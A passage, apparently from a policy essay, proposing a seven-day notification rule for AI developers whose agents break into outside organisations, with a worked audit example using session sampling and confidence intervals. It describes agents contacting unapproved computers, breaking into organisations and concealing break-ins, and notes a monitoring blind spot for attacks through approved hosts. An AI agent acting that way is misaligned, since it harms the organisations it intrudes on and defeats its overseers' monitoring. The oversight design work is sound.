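| Consequence | The company publishes the result, compensates every organisation it told late, and suspends tests with internet access until it meets the threshold for a full month |

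The seven-day deadline runs from the break-in. Under SB 53 and the EU code, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company benefits from noticing late. OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so it could have met any deadline that ran from discovery. An honest company can miss the seven-day deadline if its agent conceals the break-in well, so the threshold allows one late notice in ten. The threshold also has to be a firm number, because the EU's hate speech code set a two-thirds target for reviews and the Commission then accepted half.

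A hypothetical company's agents run two million sessions in a quarter. In 10,000 of them, an agent contacts a computer outside its approved list. The company finds that its agents broke into 60 organisations and notifies 57 of them within seven days, so by its own count it scores 95% and passes.

The auditor then reads 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions and finds ten break-ins, each at a different organisation. The company had found six of them and missed four. Since the auditor read a tenth of the sessions, the company probably missed about 40 organisations in total. The denominator rises from 60 to 100, and the score falls to 57%.

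An estimate based on four cases is rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to about 102 missed organisations, which puts the true score between 35% and 80%. The company fails at either end of that range, but in a closer case the result could depend on luck. The rule should therefore require, in advance, that the whole range be below 90% for a company to fail.

Under this standard, a company that tries to raise its score by monitoring less will lower it instead. Suppose the company cuts its monitoring, finds only 30 of the 100 organisations, and notifies all of them on time. By its own count, it scores 100%. But the auditor's sample would typically contain three break-ins that the company knew about and seven that it didn't, so the estimate of missed organisations rises to 70 and the score drops from 57% to 30%.

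The company could also bury serious cases under trivial ones. For example, it could send automatic notices to 500 websites whose public pages an agent had opened against the owners' wishes. If these counted, it would have notified 557 of 600 organisations on time, a score of 93%. The definition of the unit excludes them, because opening a public page neither alters a system nor gets past an access control. The auditor would also check a random sample of the notices and remove any that don't meet the definition, which brings the score back to 57%.

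The sampling would still miss an agent that broke into an organisation through a computer on its approved list, because the auditor would never select that session. The auditor could also read 3,000 of the other 1.99 million sessions. If none contained a break-in, the 3/n rule would put the rate below one in 1,000, which still allows for almost 2,000 missed cases. Lowering that limit to about ten cases would take some 600,000 clean sessions. People could not read that many in a quarter, so the auditor would need AI to do most of the reading and would have to test how often it overlooks a break-in.

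A government could try this without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, and a ministry that buys AI services could add the notification standard to the same contract. A supplier that missed the threshold would then owe the compensation as a contractual debt, but the rule would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.
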